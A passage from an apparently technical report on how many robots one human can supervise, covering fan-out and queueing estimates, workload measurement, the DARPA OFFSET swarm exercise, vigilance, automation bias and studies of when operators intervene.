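The waits also depend heavily on interaction time. If the supervisor needs another 20 seconds to recall each rover's situation, the average wait doubles to about 4 minutes with ten rovers and rises from 43 to 81 seconds with six. An interface that immediately shows her what a rover was doing may therefore help more than a slightly more independent rover would.

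### Ten drones and six pilots

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, compared a calculated fan-out with what people could manage. They built a mixed-reality display that shows a drone fleet as miniatures above a model of the city, and used it for a simulated building inspection. Each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took 5 seconds, taking over a drone by hand took 38 and planning a new route took 51, and the average, allowing for how often each was needed, was about 25 seconds. Dividing 263 by that average gives a fan-out of 10.6. (No 1 is added because the 263 seconds run from one interaction to the next.)

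Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in seven-minute runs. Their score on questions about the drones' condition fell from 0.86 out of 1 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. The number of points on the buildings inspected per drone hardly changed between 5 drones (39.6) and 10 (38.2), but dropped to 32.1 with 15.

With ten drones, the pilots were much less sure which drones had stopped and why, although their output was still satisfactory. Six people are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely, but one pilot's assessment was similar to the results: five drones would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be pushing it, and fifteen was suitable only for the simulator.

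Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 the more practical range. With real drones, delayed messages, poor pictures and position errors make interactions longer and more frequent. The pilots also faced more serious consequences outside the simulator, which would give them reason to spend longer on each decision.

### Requests that arrive together

The queueing model assumes that each rover gets into trouble independently of the others. In a real store, one cause can stop them all. For example, smoke can blind every camera in the building, or the radio mast can fail and the supervisor loses contact with all six rovers.

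If six rovers request help at the same moment and each needs a minute of the supervisor's time, the last one waits 5 minutes and the average wait is 2.5 minutes. With ten rovers, the last one waits 9 minutes. One such event a month barely changes that month's average wait, so nobody could detect it from the average.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out over a large area. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. City streets aren't a hazardous environment in the sense used here, but a waste store has the same weakness if one mast serves every rover, because a fault in the mast could make them all ask for help at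 once.

Xu and colleagues simulated a milder coincidence, in which a drone lost its satellite positioning while others were returning to land. The chance of position errors also rose in proportion to fleet size. A trial that tests one fault at a time would miss both effects.

Problems with the same cause can sometimes be fixed together. Restoring the mast reconnects all six rovers, so the supervisor has one job instead of six, but only if she recognises that the six alarms have one cause. If the display lists the alarms separately, she may well deal with them one at a time, starting with rover 1.

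### Robots that get worse while they wait

The model also assumes that a waiting rover stands still and needs the same minute of work however long it has waited. Some robots do behave like this, but others drain their batteries or keep accumulating a radiation dose while they wait. Crandall and colleagues allow for this kind of decline in their own account, in which a robot's performance can keep falling after the supervisor has turned to it, until she understands its situation.

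Suppose that each minute of waiting adds 15 seconds to the work a rover needs. The extra work makes the other rovers wait longer, which adds to their work too. In a rough calculation using averages, the wait with six rovers grows from 43 seconds to about 83 and settles there. With ten rovers, each round of delay creates more work than the supervisor can clear, and the wait keeps growing until nearly all the rovers are in the queue.

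Overload can arrive suddenly, so a team that runs well with eight rovers in a quiet week may run much worse with ten. One person can supervise more rovers if they can retreat to a safe place and switch off their motors while they wait for help, even if they need help just as often. Software that ranks the rovers by urgency can shorten the most dangerous waits, but it doesn't reduce the total work.

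### Commands that grow with the team

Calculating fan-out means assuming that twice as many robots require twice as much work, which is true only for some commands. Michael Lewis, who studies human–robot interaction, classifies commands by how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots.

Some commands take the same effort no matter how many robots receive them. For example, a supervisor gives the command "All rovers return to base" once, whether there are six rovers or sixty. Such group commands help explain how one person could direct more than 100 robots in the US military exercise.

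Other commands take effort in proportion to the number of robots. If the supervisor has to confirm each rover's doubtful readings, ten rovers take her ten times as long as one. Neglect time and interaction time describe this kind of work.

When robots depend on each other, the supervisor's effort grows faster than the number of robots. If the aisles are too narrow for two rovers to pass, she has to consider pairs of rovers. Six rovers form 15 pairs and ten form 45. Suppose each interaction takes 5 seconds longer for every other rover in the store, because she has to check where it is. With seven rovers, an interaction takes 90 seconds, and the interactions with the other six exactly fill the 9 minutes. She has no time for an eighth, so the need to coordinate reduces fan-out from ten to seven, even without counting the time rovers spend in a queue.

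Wong and Seet report several experiments in which workload rose with the number of robots. In one, people moved materials with one, two or four robots, and their workload was significantly higher with four. In another, people inspected areas with two, four or eight robots, and their workload was significantly higher with eight. The review also cites a prediction that workload will grow exponentially when the person has to coordinate the robots. Experiments with three team sizes can't show whether the growth is exponential, but the increase agrees with Lewis's classification.

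Most robots need more than one kind of command. Sending the whole team home takes the same effort regardless of the team's size, until one rover blocks the door and the supervisor has to deal with robots individually. A site that plans its staffing around group commands still needs enough people for these situations.

### Why disaster teams use more people than robots

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots at disaster sites, proposed a rule that points the other way:

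people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is equipment the vehicle carries for the mission, such as a camera for finding victims. One robot with one such camera needs three people: one to drive, one to study the pictures and one to look after the safety of the operation. By this rule, the six rovers, with one instrument each, would need 13 people, whereas the fan-out calculation gave one person for ten rovers.

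Much of the difference comes from neglect time. A robot in fresh rubble has no map, may get stuck at any moment and usually has a person driving it. Its neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out formula gives 0/IT + 1 = 1. Under both rules, such a robot needs a dedicated person.

Fan-out counts the time a person needs to keep a robot moving, but not the time needed to handle its payload, which includes looking at what the robot has found. Software can check a rover's radiation reading against a limit, but deciding whether a grey shape under dust is a hand takes a person's full attention, which a driver can't give while trying not to tip the robot over. The military sometimes divides these jobs between two people. According to Wong and Seet, the Reaper, a large military drone, requires a pilot and a separate payload operator.

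The extra person is there because the team itself may be in danger, unlike the supervisor of the waste store. But the danger is also a reason to keep people away. Wong and Seet note that after the attack on the World Trade Center, fire chiefs wanted as few people as possible at the site. Moving the payload operator to a safe place far away would meet both demands if the radio link were good enough, but at a disaster site it often isn't.

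The right rule depends on the situation. Fan-out suits routine patrols in a mapped building where a stopped robot can wait. When a rover in the waste store gets stuck beside a leaking drum, the work starts to resemble disaster response, and the supervisor needs someone else to take over the other five robots.

### What recent averages leave out

Recent research on robot learning has produced some very low estimates of the supervisor's load. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks such as putting a disk on a rod. An arm practised by itself, alternately doing and undoing the task, and an operator stepped in only when the arm failed to restore the starting position. In the disk task, the operator spent 21 seconds intervening during about 41 minutes of practice.

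From such figures they estimated how busy one operator would be with ten arms:

load = number of robots × intervention time/practice time

For the disk task this gives 10 × 21/2472, or 8.5 per cent. The other three tasks give between 22.3 and 30.8 per cent. Nobody ran ten arms at once, so these estimates are single-arm figures multiplied by ten. Qiao and colleagues state that the averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

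Taken literally, the disk figure implies that one person could supervise more than 100 arms. But it counts only the seconds the operator spent restoring the scene, not the time spent noticing the problem, recalling which arm was doing what or walking over to it. Failed attempts also did no harm because the arms were practising and learned from their failures, whereas a rover that punctures a drum can't undo the damage by trying again.

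In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve real robots in a laboratory. One stayed at a control station and took over robots remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The other walked among the robots, decided which ones needed a takeover and reset their workspaces by hand. Zhai and colleagues separated the roles to reduce task switching and because a skilled remote operator can take weeks or months to train.

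This laboratory assigned six robots to each person, which doesn't show that seven would have been too many. The ratio also can't be copied in the waste store, because nobody can walk among the rovers there and put things back.

Two supervisors in the store could share all twelve rovers instead of taking six each, with each helping whichever rover had waited longest. In the queueing model, this cuts the average wait from 43 seconds to 19, because one supervisor can help a rover while the other is busy. But each supervisor would then have to keep track of all twelve. If recalling a rover's situation took an extra 20 seconds per interaction as a result, the average wait would rise to 44 seconds, about the same as without sharing.

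### Choosing a number for the store

A site can start these calculations from the longest wait it can accept. Suppose a rover in the store can safely wait 5 minutes, and the person in charge accepts a longer wait for no more than 2 per cent of requests. With one-minute interactions, the share of requests that wait longer than 5 minutes is 1.6 per cent for six rovers and 2.7 per cent for seven, so one person can supervise at most six.

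If the supervisor needs 20 more seconds per interaction to recall the rover's situation, 6.3 per cent of requests wait too long with six rovers, and the supervisor can handle at most four within the limit. The original formula would still give a maximum of seven.

No formula gives the wait after a failure that affects several robots at once, so the site has to test for it. Staff can switch off the radio mast during a quiet shift, with the rovers in places where they can safely stop, and time how long it takes for the last rover to start working again.

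## Measuring whether the supervisor is keeping up

In the queueing model, a supervisor with six rovers is busy 56 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure her effort. Confirming a reading and backing a rover out from between two racks may each take a minute, but the second leaves her far less able to notice anything else. To capture this difference, researchers measure workload by asking people about their effort, giving them a second task, or recording signals from their bodies.

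### Asking the supervisor

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people weight the scales by how much each mattered in the task. *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024) describes NASA-TLX as the predominant workload tool in research on driving robots from a distance.

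*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) repeats earlier critics' warning that a single total workload score can hide the cause of the load. If two supervisors both score 60, one because the rovers request help too often and the other because a menu is frustrating to use, taking away a rover would help only the first.

Timing is a bigger problem for the waste store. As *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out, people fill in the questionnaire only after finishing the task. A supervisor who had 58 quiet minutes and two overwhelming ones has to give one answer for the whole hour.

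People can also rate their workload as acceptable while their work gets worse. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, had eight pairs of people deal with a simulated emergency in a copy of an Austrian nuclear plant. One person flew a drone and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. When partners in the same room had separate displays instead of a shared one, collisions rose from 0.9 to 3.3 per run, and correct answers to questions about the situation fell from 91 to 69 per cent. The average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 38.2 to 42.0, but neither that change nor the changes in heart rate and skin conductance were statistically significant. With 16 people, the researchers could have missed a small rise in workload, but someone relying on the questionnaire alone would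 have had no reason to reject the separate displays.

### Giving the supervisor a second task

An experimenter can measure a supervisor's spare capacity by giving her a second task and scoring her on it. The rotated shapes that Chiou and colleagues used to make people busier in the maze experiment described earlier could also serve this purpose. Suppose the supervisor has to acknowledge a tone. If she normally takes two seconds but takes eight when four rovers need her attention, she has little capacity to spare, even if she is still handling the rovers well.

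A site can measure a supervisor's spare capacity by giving her an extra task, such as responding to tones, but this adds to her load. People also choose which task to prioritize, so a good score on the tones may mean that she has neglected a rover. The result also depends on which senses the tasks share. A spoken question may show spare capacity in a supervisor whose eyes are fully occupied. A site can avoid some of these problems by timing a duty that is already part of the job, such as answering the team leader's radio calls.

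### Recording signals from the body

Body sensors can record continuously without interrupting the supervisor. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviewed 37 recent sources and found a trade-off between how specific a signal is to mental work and how easy the sensor is to wear.

Under mental load the heart usually beats faster and more regularly, but heat, movement and emotion affect it too. The same factors affect sweating, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. Pupils widen with effort, but also in dim light. Breathing is hard to use as a measure when a supervisor spends her shift on the radio, because talking disrupts it. Electrical activity at the front of the scalp is most directly linked to mental work, but movement spoils the recording and the equipment takes time to fit.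 Alsanousi and Prabhu found no single measure that was both specific to mental load and ready for field use.

Combining sensors doesn't necessarily solve this. For *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues recorded brain, heart and eye signals from 150 people who were watching for threats and changes in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. The individual measures were reliable, and several changed with the difficulty of the task, but they didn't agree well enough to be treated as measures of a single quantity called workload. A site would want to judge individual operators, and Matthews and colleagues advise particular caution in doing that.

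### Too little to do

Performance can also suffer when workload is too low, because a person with nothing to do may stop paying attention. By the queueing calculation, a supervisor with three rovers would be free about 70 per cent of the time. She would have enough time to handle an emergency but might be slow to notice one. Removing robots is therefore not always safer, and a site has to test supervisors during quiet hours as well as busy ones.

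### The swarm at Fort Campbell

In November 2021, researchers took workload sensors to the last field exercise of OFFSET, a robot swarm programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

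The swarm consisted of small commercial drones and wheeled rovers, with simulated vehicles added in many shifts. They searched the town for printed codes that stood for hostile people, explosives and intelligence. Some codes came with a radio beacon that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. It showed a three-dimensional model of the town that the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers. When the commander pointed at a vehicle, a symbol appeared showing its type, battery level, radio link and current task. Robots on the same task appeared as a group in one colour.

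The commander gave groups of robots commands called "tactics." The commander could select a building and order a survey, and the software would pick nearby drones with suitable cameras. The robots then planned their own routes. The team had also written mission plans in advance, and the commander released each phase with a virtual button. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compared this to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

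Two people took turns as commander. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software combined mental, physical, speech, hearing and vision workload into one estimate. The researchers counted an estimate of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

Over twelve shifts, Adams and colleagues obtained 12,181 usable workload estimates, of which 377 were overload and none underload. They give the overload share as 3.2 per cent, but it is 3.1. They seem to have divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, the overload adds up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

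They also write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently. Both statements are true, because this one describes how often overload began and the other describes how much of the time it took up. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, mostly in short spells. It was also concentrated in certain periods, which an average over 17 hours does not show. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team launched as many robots as it could, and 16.2 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were above the overload threshold.

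The number of vehicles explains surprisingly little of the pattern:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Changed repeatedly during radio failures | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real and 50 simulated, with two commanders | 0% (one commander measured) |

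The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came on 17 November, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to issue commands that didn't work. The longest on 16 November lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. In both cases the commander was trying to find out what was happening, and group commands don't speed that up.

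The measurements were rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so for the visual part of workload the researchers used an average from a model of a person supervising one drone. A commander whose eyes were overloaded would not have scored higher, yet one of the two said vision contributed more to workload than any of the other four parts. The noise meter also failed for long periods, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values from a realistic range. Stress probably pushed some estimates too high, since one commander registered as physically overloaded while hardly moving.

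A score that doesn't indicate underload is also weak evidence. On 18 November, a commander who was only waiting for a colleague to start the mission scored 36, well inside the normal range, partly because the filled-in values set a minimum for the total.

The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and these ratings often differed from the sensor-based estimates. The shift with the highest average estimate, on the afternoon of 11 November, had the lowest average self-rating. On 17 November, the one rating that would have coincided with a high estimate is missing because of distraction.

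### How far the "yes" reaches

Both commanders had been on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. They used the interface three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do and may not hold for a newly trained supervisor in a waste store.

One person commanded the swarm, but other people wrote the plans, ran the software that distributed commands, changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and passed on messages. This fits the rule for disaster sites, which counts everyone the operation needs.

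The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On the main days with sensor data and a single commander, the team had between 81 and 93 real robots. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but that count includes simulated ones, which never get stuck or crash. On 18 November the team had 140 real robots, but it also had two commanders.

Most mistakes had minor consequences, unlike those in the store, because a neutralised robot came back into play. But some could hurt people, and one commander felt "red lined" when picking out simulated drones one by one, knowing that launching a real one could endanger the safety crew. When position reports were at least half a minute late, the same commander kept giving orders and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." A supervisor working from outdated positions may still have a normal workload score.

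The exercise shows that a well-supported expert can launch and redirect dozens of robots with group commands, and that overload was brief in those conditions. It does not justify assigning 100 robots to one person where each robot may need an individual decision.

### When the team grows or shrinks

Robots also join and leave a team during a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the person watching. In two online studies, with 16 and 18 people, participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

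The researchers compared clips that showed the same number of drones but followed clips with different numbers. In the first study, the number changed by at most two between clips. Compared with people who had seen no change, those whose previous clip had two fewer drones tended to report equal or lower workload. Those whose previous clip had two more tended to report equal or higher workload, as though some of the earlier effort remained. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

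In the second study, the number of drones changed by up to 16. When it changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases, while the differences in felt workload faded. After a large increase, people missed more drones but rated the work no harder than usual for that number. A supervisor who says she feels fine just after four rovers have joined may therefore be wrong about how well she is watching them.

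Hunt and colleagues explain the fading as a mental "reset" after a shock, and suggest that designers could use large changes deliberately to clear leftover workload. The evidence for this is thin. They had predicted that larger jumps would push felt workload further from its usual level, but it moved closer. This doesn't justify shocking a supervisor on purpose, especially with an increase that makes her less accurate.

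Spotting a vanished drone is also a small part of supervision. Software can report the loss immediately, but the supervisor has to find out why the drone stopped, decide whether the others are in danger and give its work to another robot. Losing rover 3 in the store leaves an aisle unmeasured, so it may give the supervisor more to do, whereas a drone missing from the clips left no work behind. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only monitoring, and that giving out tasks and handling new problems would take more of an operator's time.

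### Predicting overload a few minutes ahead

By the time a sensor detects overload, the supervisor may already be making mistakes. A warning two minutes earlier would let the software hold back routine requests or call in a colleague. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2025) tested how early such a warning could come and how much past data (the "lag horizon") it needs.

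In one study, 64 people wore sensors while supervising a simulated aircraft for 52.5 minutes. They walked between stations to keep a target centred, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls. The load switched between low, normal and high every seven and a half minutes. Neural networks predicted a participant's workload after training on data from the other participants. Some networks used only past values of the quantity they were predicting, while others used all seven parts into which this version of the method divides workload.

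The table gives the correlation between predicted and reference values for overall workload. A value of 1 means the predictions rank the moments in the same order as the reference values, and 0 means they are no help in ranking them. Giolando and Adams accept any value above 0.5.

| Time ahead | Assuming workload stays the same | Overall workload only, past 4 minutes | All seven parts, past 30 seconds | All seven parts, past 4 minutes |
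|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2 minutes | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 4 minutes | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Assuming that nothing will change gives fairly good predictions one minute ahead. The networks help more when predicting two minutes ahead, where data on all seven parts make up for a shorter history. To predict four minutes ahead, every method needed the full four minutes of past data to reach an acceptable score.

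That last result may depend on the experiment. Giolando and Adams attribute the improvement to a repeating pattern in the data, and a load that changes every seven and a half minutes could easily produce one. Faults in a waste store don't occur at regular intervals. The reference values also came from a model of how demanding each task should be, so the networks predicted the demands of the schedule. Nobody checked whether they could predict a person's mistakes. Past heartbeat data can't reveal that a radio mast is about to fail. Prediction might help with a load that builds gradually, but a site shouldn't treat a warning system as a reason to assign more rovers.

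### A test for the site

Since every measure misses something, a site should judge its staffing mainly by whether the supervisor does the work safely, and use workload to explain the result. The person in charge sets the limits before the tests begin. For the store, the limits might be that no rover waits more than 5 minutes, no command goes to the wrong rover, and nobody grants consent without checking the camera picture.

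| Load to test | What happens | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hour | Nothing for 50 minutes, then one rover stops making progress without an alarm | She notices too late |
| Ordinary hour | The usual mix of requests | Any limit broken |
| Busiest normal period | The most requests in the site's records | Any limit broken |
| Change of team | Two rovers join, or one fails and its aisle needs another | A rover or an aisle forgotten |
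| Worst credible minute | Several demands with a common cause arrive together | Any limit broken before the situation is stable |

The worst credible minute is the hardest combination of events that could plausibly happen at the site, given its layout and fault records. In the store, it is a minute in which the radio mast fails and comes back, all six rovers send help requests, their positions on the map are half a minute old, and the team leader phones for a report. Staff should rehearse this in a simulator or with the rovers away from the drums.

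Tests should involve the people who will do the job, at both the start and the end of a shift, with only the help they normally have. An observer records waiting times, wrong commands and missed requests, and asks for a NASA-TLX workload rating straight after each test, keeping the six scales separate. If the site uses body sensors, recording has to continue well beyond the most demanding minute, because the body's signals take time to respond. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that held each level of workload for five minutes for this reason.

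If the supervisor breaks a limit, the site repeats the test with one rover fewer. Suppose each of the six rovers needs a minute and the phone call takes another. The last rover then waits 6 minutes, which is too long. With five rovers it waits 5 minutes, just within the limit, so the site should assign no more than five, even if her average workload is low and she says she felt relaxed. If she still fails with two rovers, the number of rovers isn't the cause, and the site has to fix the display, the radio link or the training before she supervises any in the store.

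If the supervisor's workload rating is high but she makes no mistakes, that is a reason to look for the cause and test again, and to add no rovers in the meantime. If she passes the busy tests but fails the quiet one, taking away rovers would probably make things worse, and she needs shorter watches or other useful work instead.

A single successful run is weak evidence that a supervisor is keeping up. Even if she completes ten independent runs of the worst minute without failing, her true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After thirty such runs, the upper limit is still about 10 per cent.

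## Noticing trouble and stepping in

A rover in the waste store has lost track of its own position and is driving at 0.5 metres per second towards a drum 10 metres away. It will hit the drum in 20 seconds. To prevent this, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and regain the picture, which means working out where the rover is and what it was doing. She then has to decide what to do and send a command, which still has to cross the radio link. With invented but plausible times, the intervention goes like this:

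| Step | Time | Rover's distance from the drum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 8 seconds | 6 metres |
| Regain the picture | 10 seconds | 1 metre |
| Decide | 4 seconds | Collision halfway through this step |
| Send the command and wait for the link | 2 seconds | Too late |

The steps add up to 24 seconds, so the command arrives 4 seconds after the collision, and the rover would also need time to brake. The rover therefore has to detect the drum and stop without waiting for anyone.

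*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes robots that measured the distance to nearby obstacles by laser and sonar, slowed down in small steps, and stopped about two inches (5 centimetres) away, whatever speed the operator commanded. This kind of stop works even when a robot's map is wrong, because it depends on the measured distance. The joystick also vibrated if the operator kept pushing towards the obstacle, so the operator could tell why the robot wasn't obeying.

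An alarm that cut noticing from 8 seconds to 2 would let the supervisor's command arrive after 18 seconds, when the rover is a metre from the drum. A button that stops every rover would help more, because she could press it before she understood the problem. Noticing the problem and sending the stop command would take 10 seconds, leaving the rover 5 metres from the drum. The button is worth having as a backup, but it won't help if the link is down or she is looking elsewhere. In the queueing model, a rover in a team of six waits 43 seconds on average for her attention, and in that time this one would drive more than 20 metres.

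A supervisor can help much more with trouble that develops over minutes, such as a rover that is wedged between two racks and slowly accumulating a radiation dose. The commands are no harder, but nothing forces her to notice the problem. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) discusses measuring the delay between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the person identifies that need. A site can measure this delay by comparing the rover's log with a recording of the supervisor's screen. From interviews with 16 people who work with robots, Senaratne and colleagues conclude that a supervisor doesn't need to know everything all the time. How much she needs to know changes with the difficulty of the surroundings and the robot's abilities, and trouble starts when she knows less than she needs to.

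### Why people notice late

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about one double step in six in the first half-hour, and about one in four after that. Their vigilance declined even though they were awake and willing and had nothing else to do. A rover supervisor's work is more varied, but in a quiet hour it becomes similar to theirs.

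Supervisors who have other work to do can miss failures in a system that is usually reliable. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. People whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. This complacency looks more like a reasonable way to divide attention than laziness, because somebody with three jobs checks the one that usually needs no help least often. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and reported that simple practice didn't remove it.

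A supervisor with automation bias gives a machine's output, or the lack of an alarm, more weight than it deserves given the other evidence she has. Without an alarm, she may assume that all six rovers are moving, even though one camera picture hasn't changed for five minutes. She may also act on a wrong suggestion, for example by sending a rover down an aisle that the map marks as clear when the camera shows a fallen bracket.

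Research on driving shows that a person's situation awareness under automation depends on what else they are doing. A 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness with automation than when driving manually. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies found many more glances away from the road under partial automation and others didn't.

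A supervisor who has only been watching takes longer to understand a problem, even after noticing it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this out-of-the-loop problem by having people choose routes with help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, people who had left the whole decision to the system took longer to decide for themselves than people who had worked without it. They had perceived the basic facts just as well but understood them less. In the rover example, this would lengthen the 10 seconds for understanding the situation again. A louder alarm wouldn't shorten that step, but keeping the supervisor involved in some decisions might, since people who had shared the decision with the system lost less of their understanding.

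### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the others, which are mostly difficult or unforeseen. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more than ordinary skill.

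Automation removes the routine work through which operators learn and keep that skill. People learn how a machine behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants ran well partly because their operators had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack this advantage.

If the rovers get stuck 200 times a year and free themselves in 95 per cent of cases, five supervisors share the remaining ten, and each frees a rover by hand about twice a year. If better software raises the success rate to 99 per cent, only two cases are left, and at least three of the supervisors get no practice. Those two cases are probably the worst of the original 200. One of Bainbridge's ironies was that a site has to spend more on training as its automation improves.

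In her paper, she argues from industrial experience and gives no figure for how fast skill decays. She also points out that simulator practice, the obvious remedy, is limited because an instructor can only simulate faults that somebody has thought of. For the store, regular manual driving in an area without drums seems a sensible addition, because it keeps up a general feel for the rovers that also helps in unforeseen cases.

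### The dispute over what happens when automation fails

If Bainbridge is right, the more a machine normally does, the worse people should be at handling its failures. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to look for this pattern. The degree of automation was higher if the machine worked at a higher level or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. More automation improved routine performance and tended to lower workload, but it also tended to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

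The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. A supervisor who picks routes from an automatic radiation map has to look at it each time, so she may spot an odd reading. If the software also picks the routes, she may not look at the map until a rover is in the wrong place.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, considered the evidence for the trade-off weak in complex work. They tested for it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), replied that the experiment hadn't tested the effect properly. They objected to the type of automation and the study's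 measure of situation awareness. They added that the study didn't measure routine performance and may have been too small to detect a difference.

The reply weakens the nuclear result but doesn't turn it into support for the lumberjack effect. The nuclear study may be too small to find an effect, which makes it poor evidence that there is none, but the 18 experiments can't show how trained professionals behave in a real control room. The rover supervisor's position is somewhere in between, since she knows her machines well but has no crew beside her to catch what she misses. A site can't settle the question from the literature, so it has to measure how its own supervisors handle failures. The quiet-hour test does this by having a rover silently stop making progress after 50 uneventful minutes, and good results in ordinary hours can't replace it.

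### Stepping in too early

A supervisor who notices trouble quickly can still interrupt a robot that would have recovered by itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people step in and whether it helps. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven were intermediate users who knew something about robotics but not this simulator, and five were experienced.

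In each tunnel the robot ran into trouble at a planned point, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Everyone saw the same recording and could intervene once, by placing waypoints. Intervening ended the run, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with those waypoints.

| | Novice | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Earliest | Later, closer to the planned failure | Later, closer to the planned failure |
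| Waypoints | Often pointed the robot the wrong way | Often pointed the robot the wrong way | Consistent, and led away from the trouble |
| Area explored, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time. One intermediate user waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into the narrow passage where it would get stuck, so they had difficulties besides timing.

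In the third tunnel, the robot explored more by itself than with people's help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed. Supervisors can easily see when a robot is stuck, but to notice one driving smoothly to the wrong place, they need to know where it should be going.

Only 19 people rated their confidence, but among them the novices were about as confident as the experienced users. The novices' interventions produced no measurable gain, however, so site managers shouldn't decide who is ready to supervise by asking people whether they feel ready.

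Twenty-five of the 27 said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred being asked to having to spot the problem themselves. Jiang and colleagues say this preference was stronger among novices, but they found no significant effect of expertise when they tested for it. Help requests could let supervisors notice trouble much sooner, provided the robot can detect that it needs help.

The differences between groups are uncertain, partly because only five participants were experienced users. The analysis also seems to treat the 108 interventions (27 people in four tunnels) as independent, since it uses 96 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating random variation. Someone who steps in early in one tunnel probably does so in the others, so a comparison of expertise should be based on 27 people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom. The differences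 may therefore be less statistically significant than reported.

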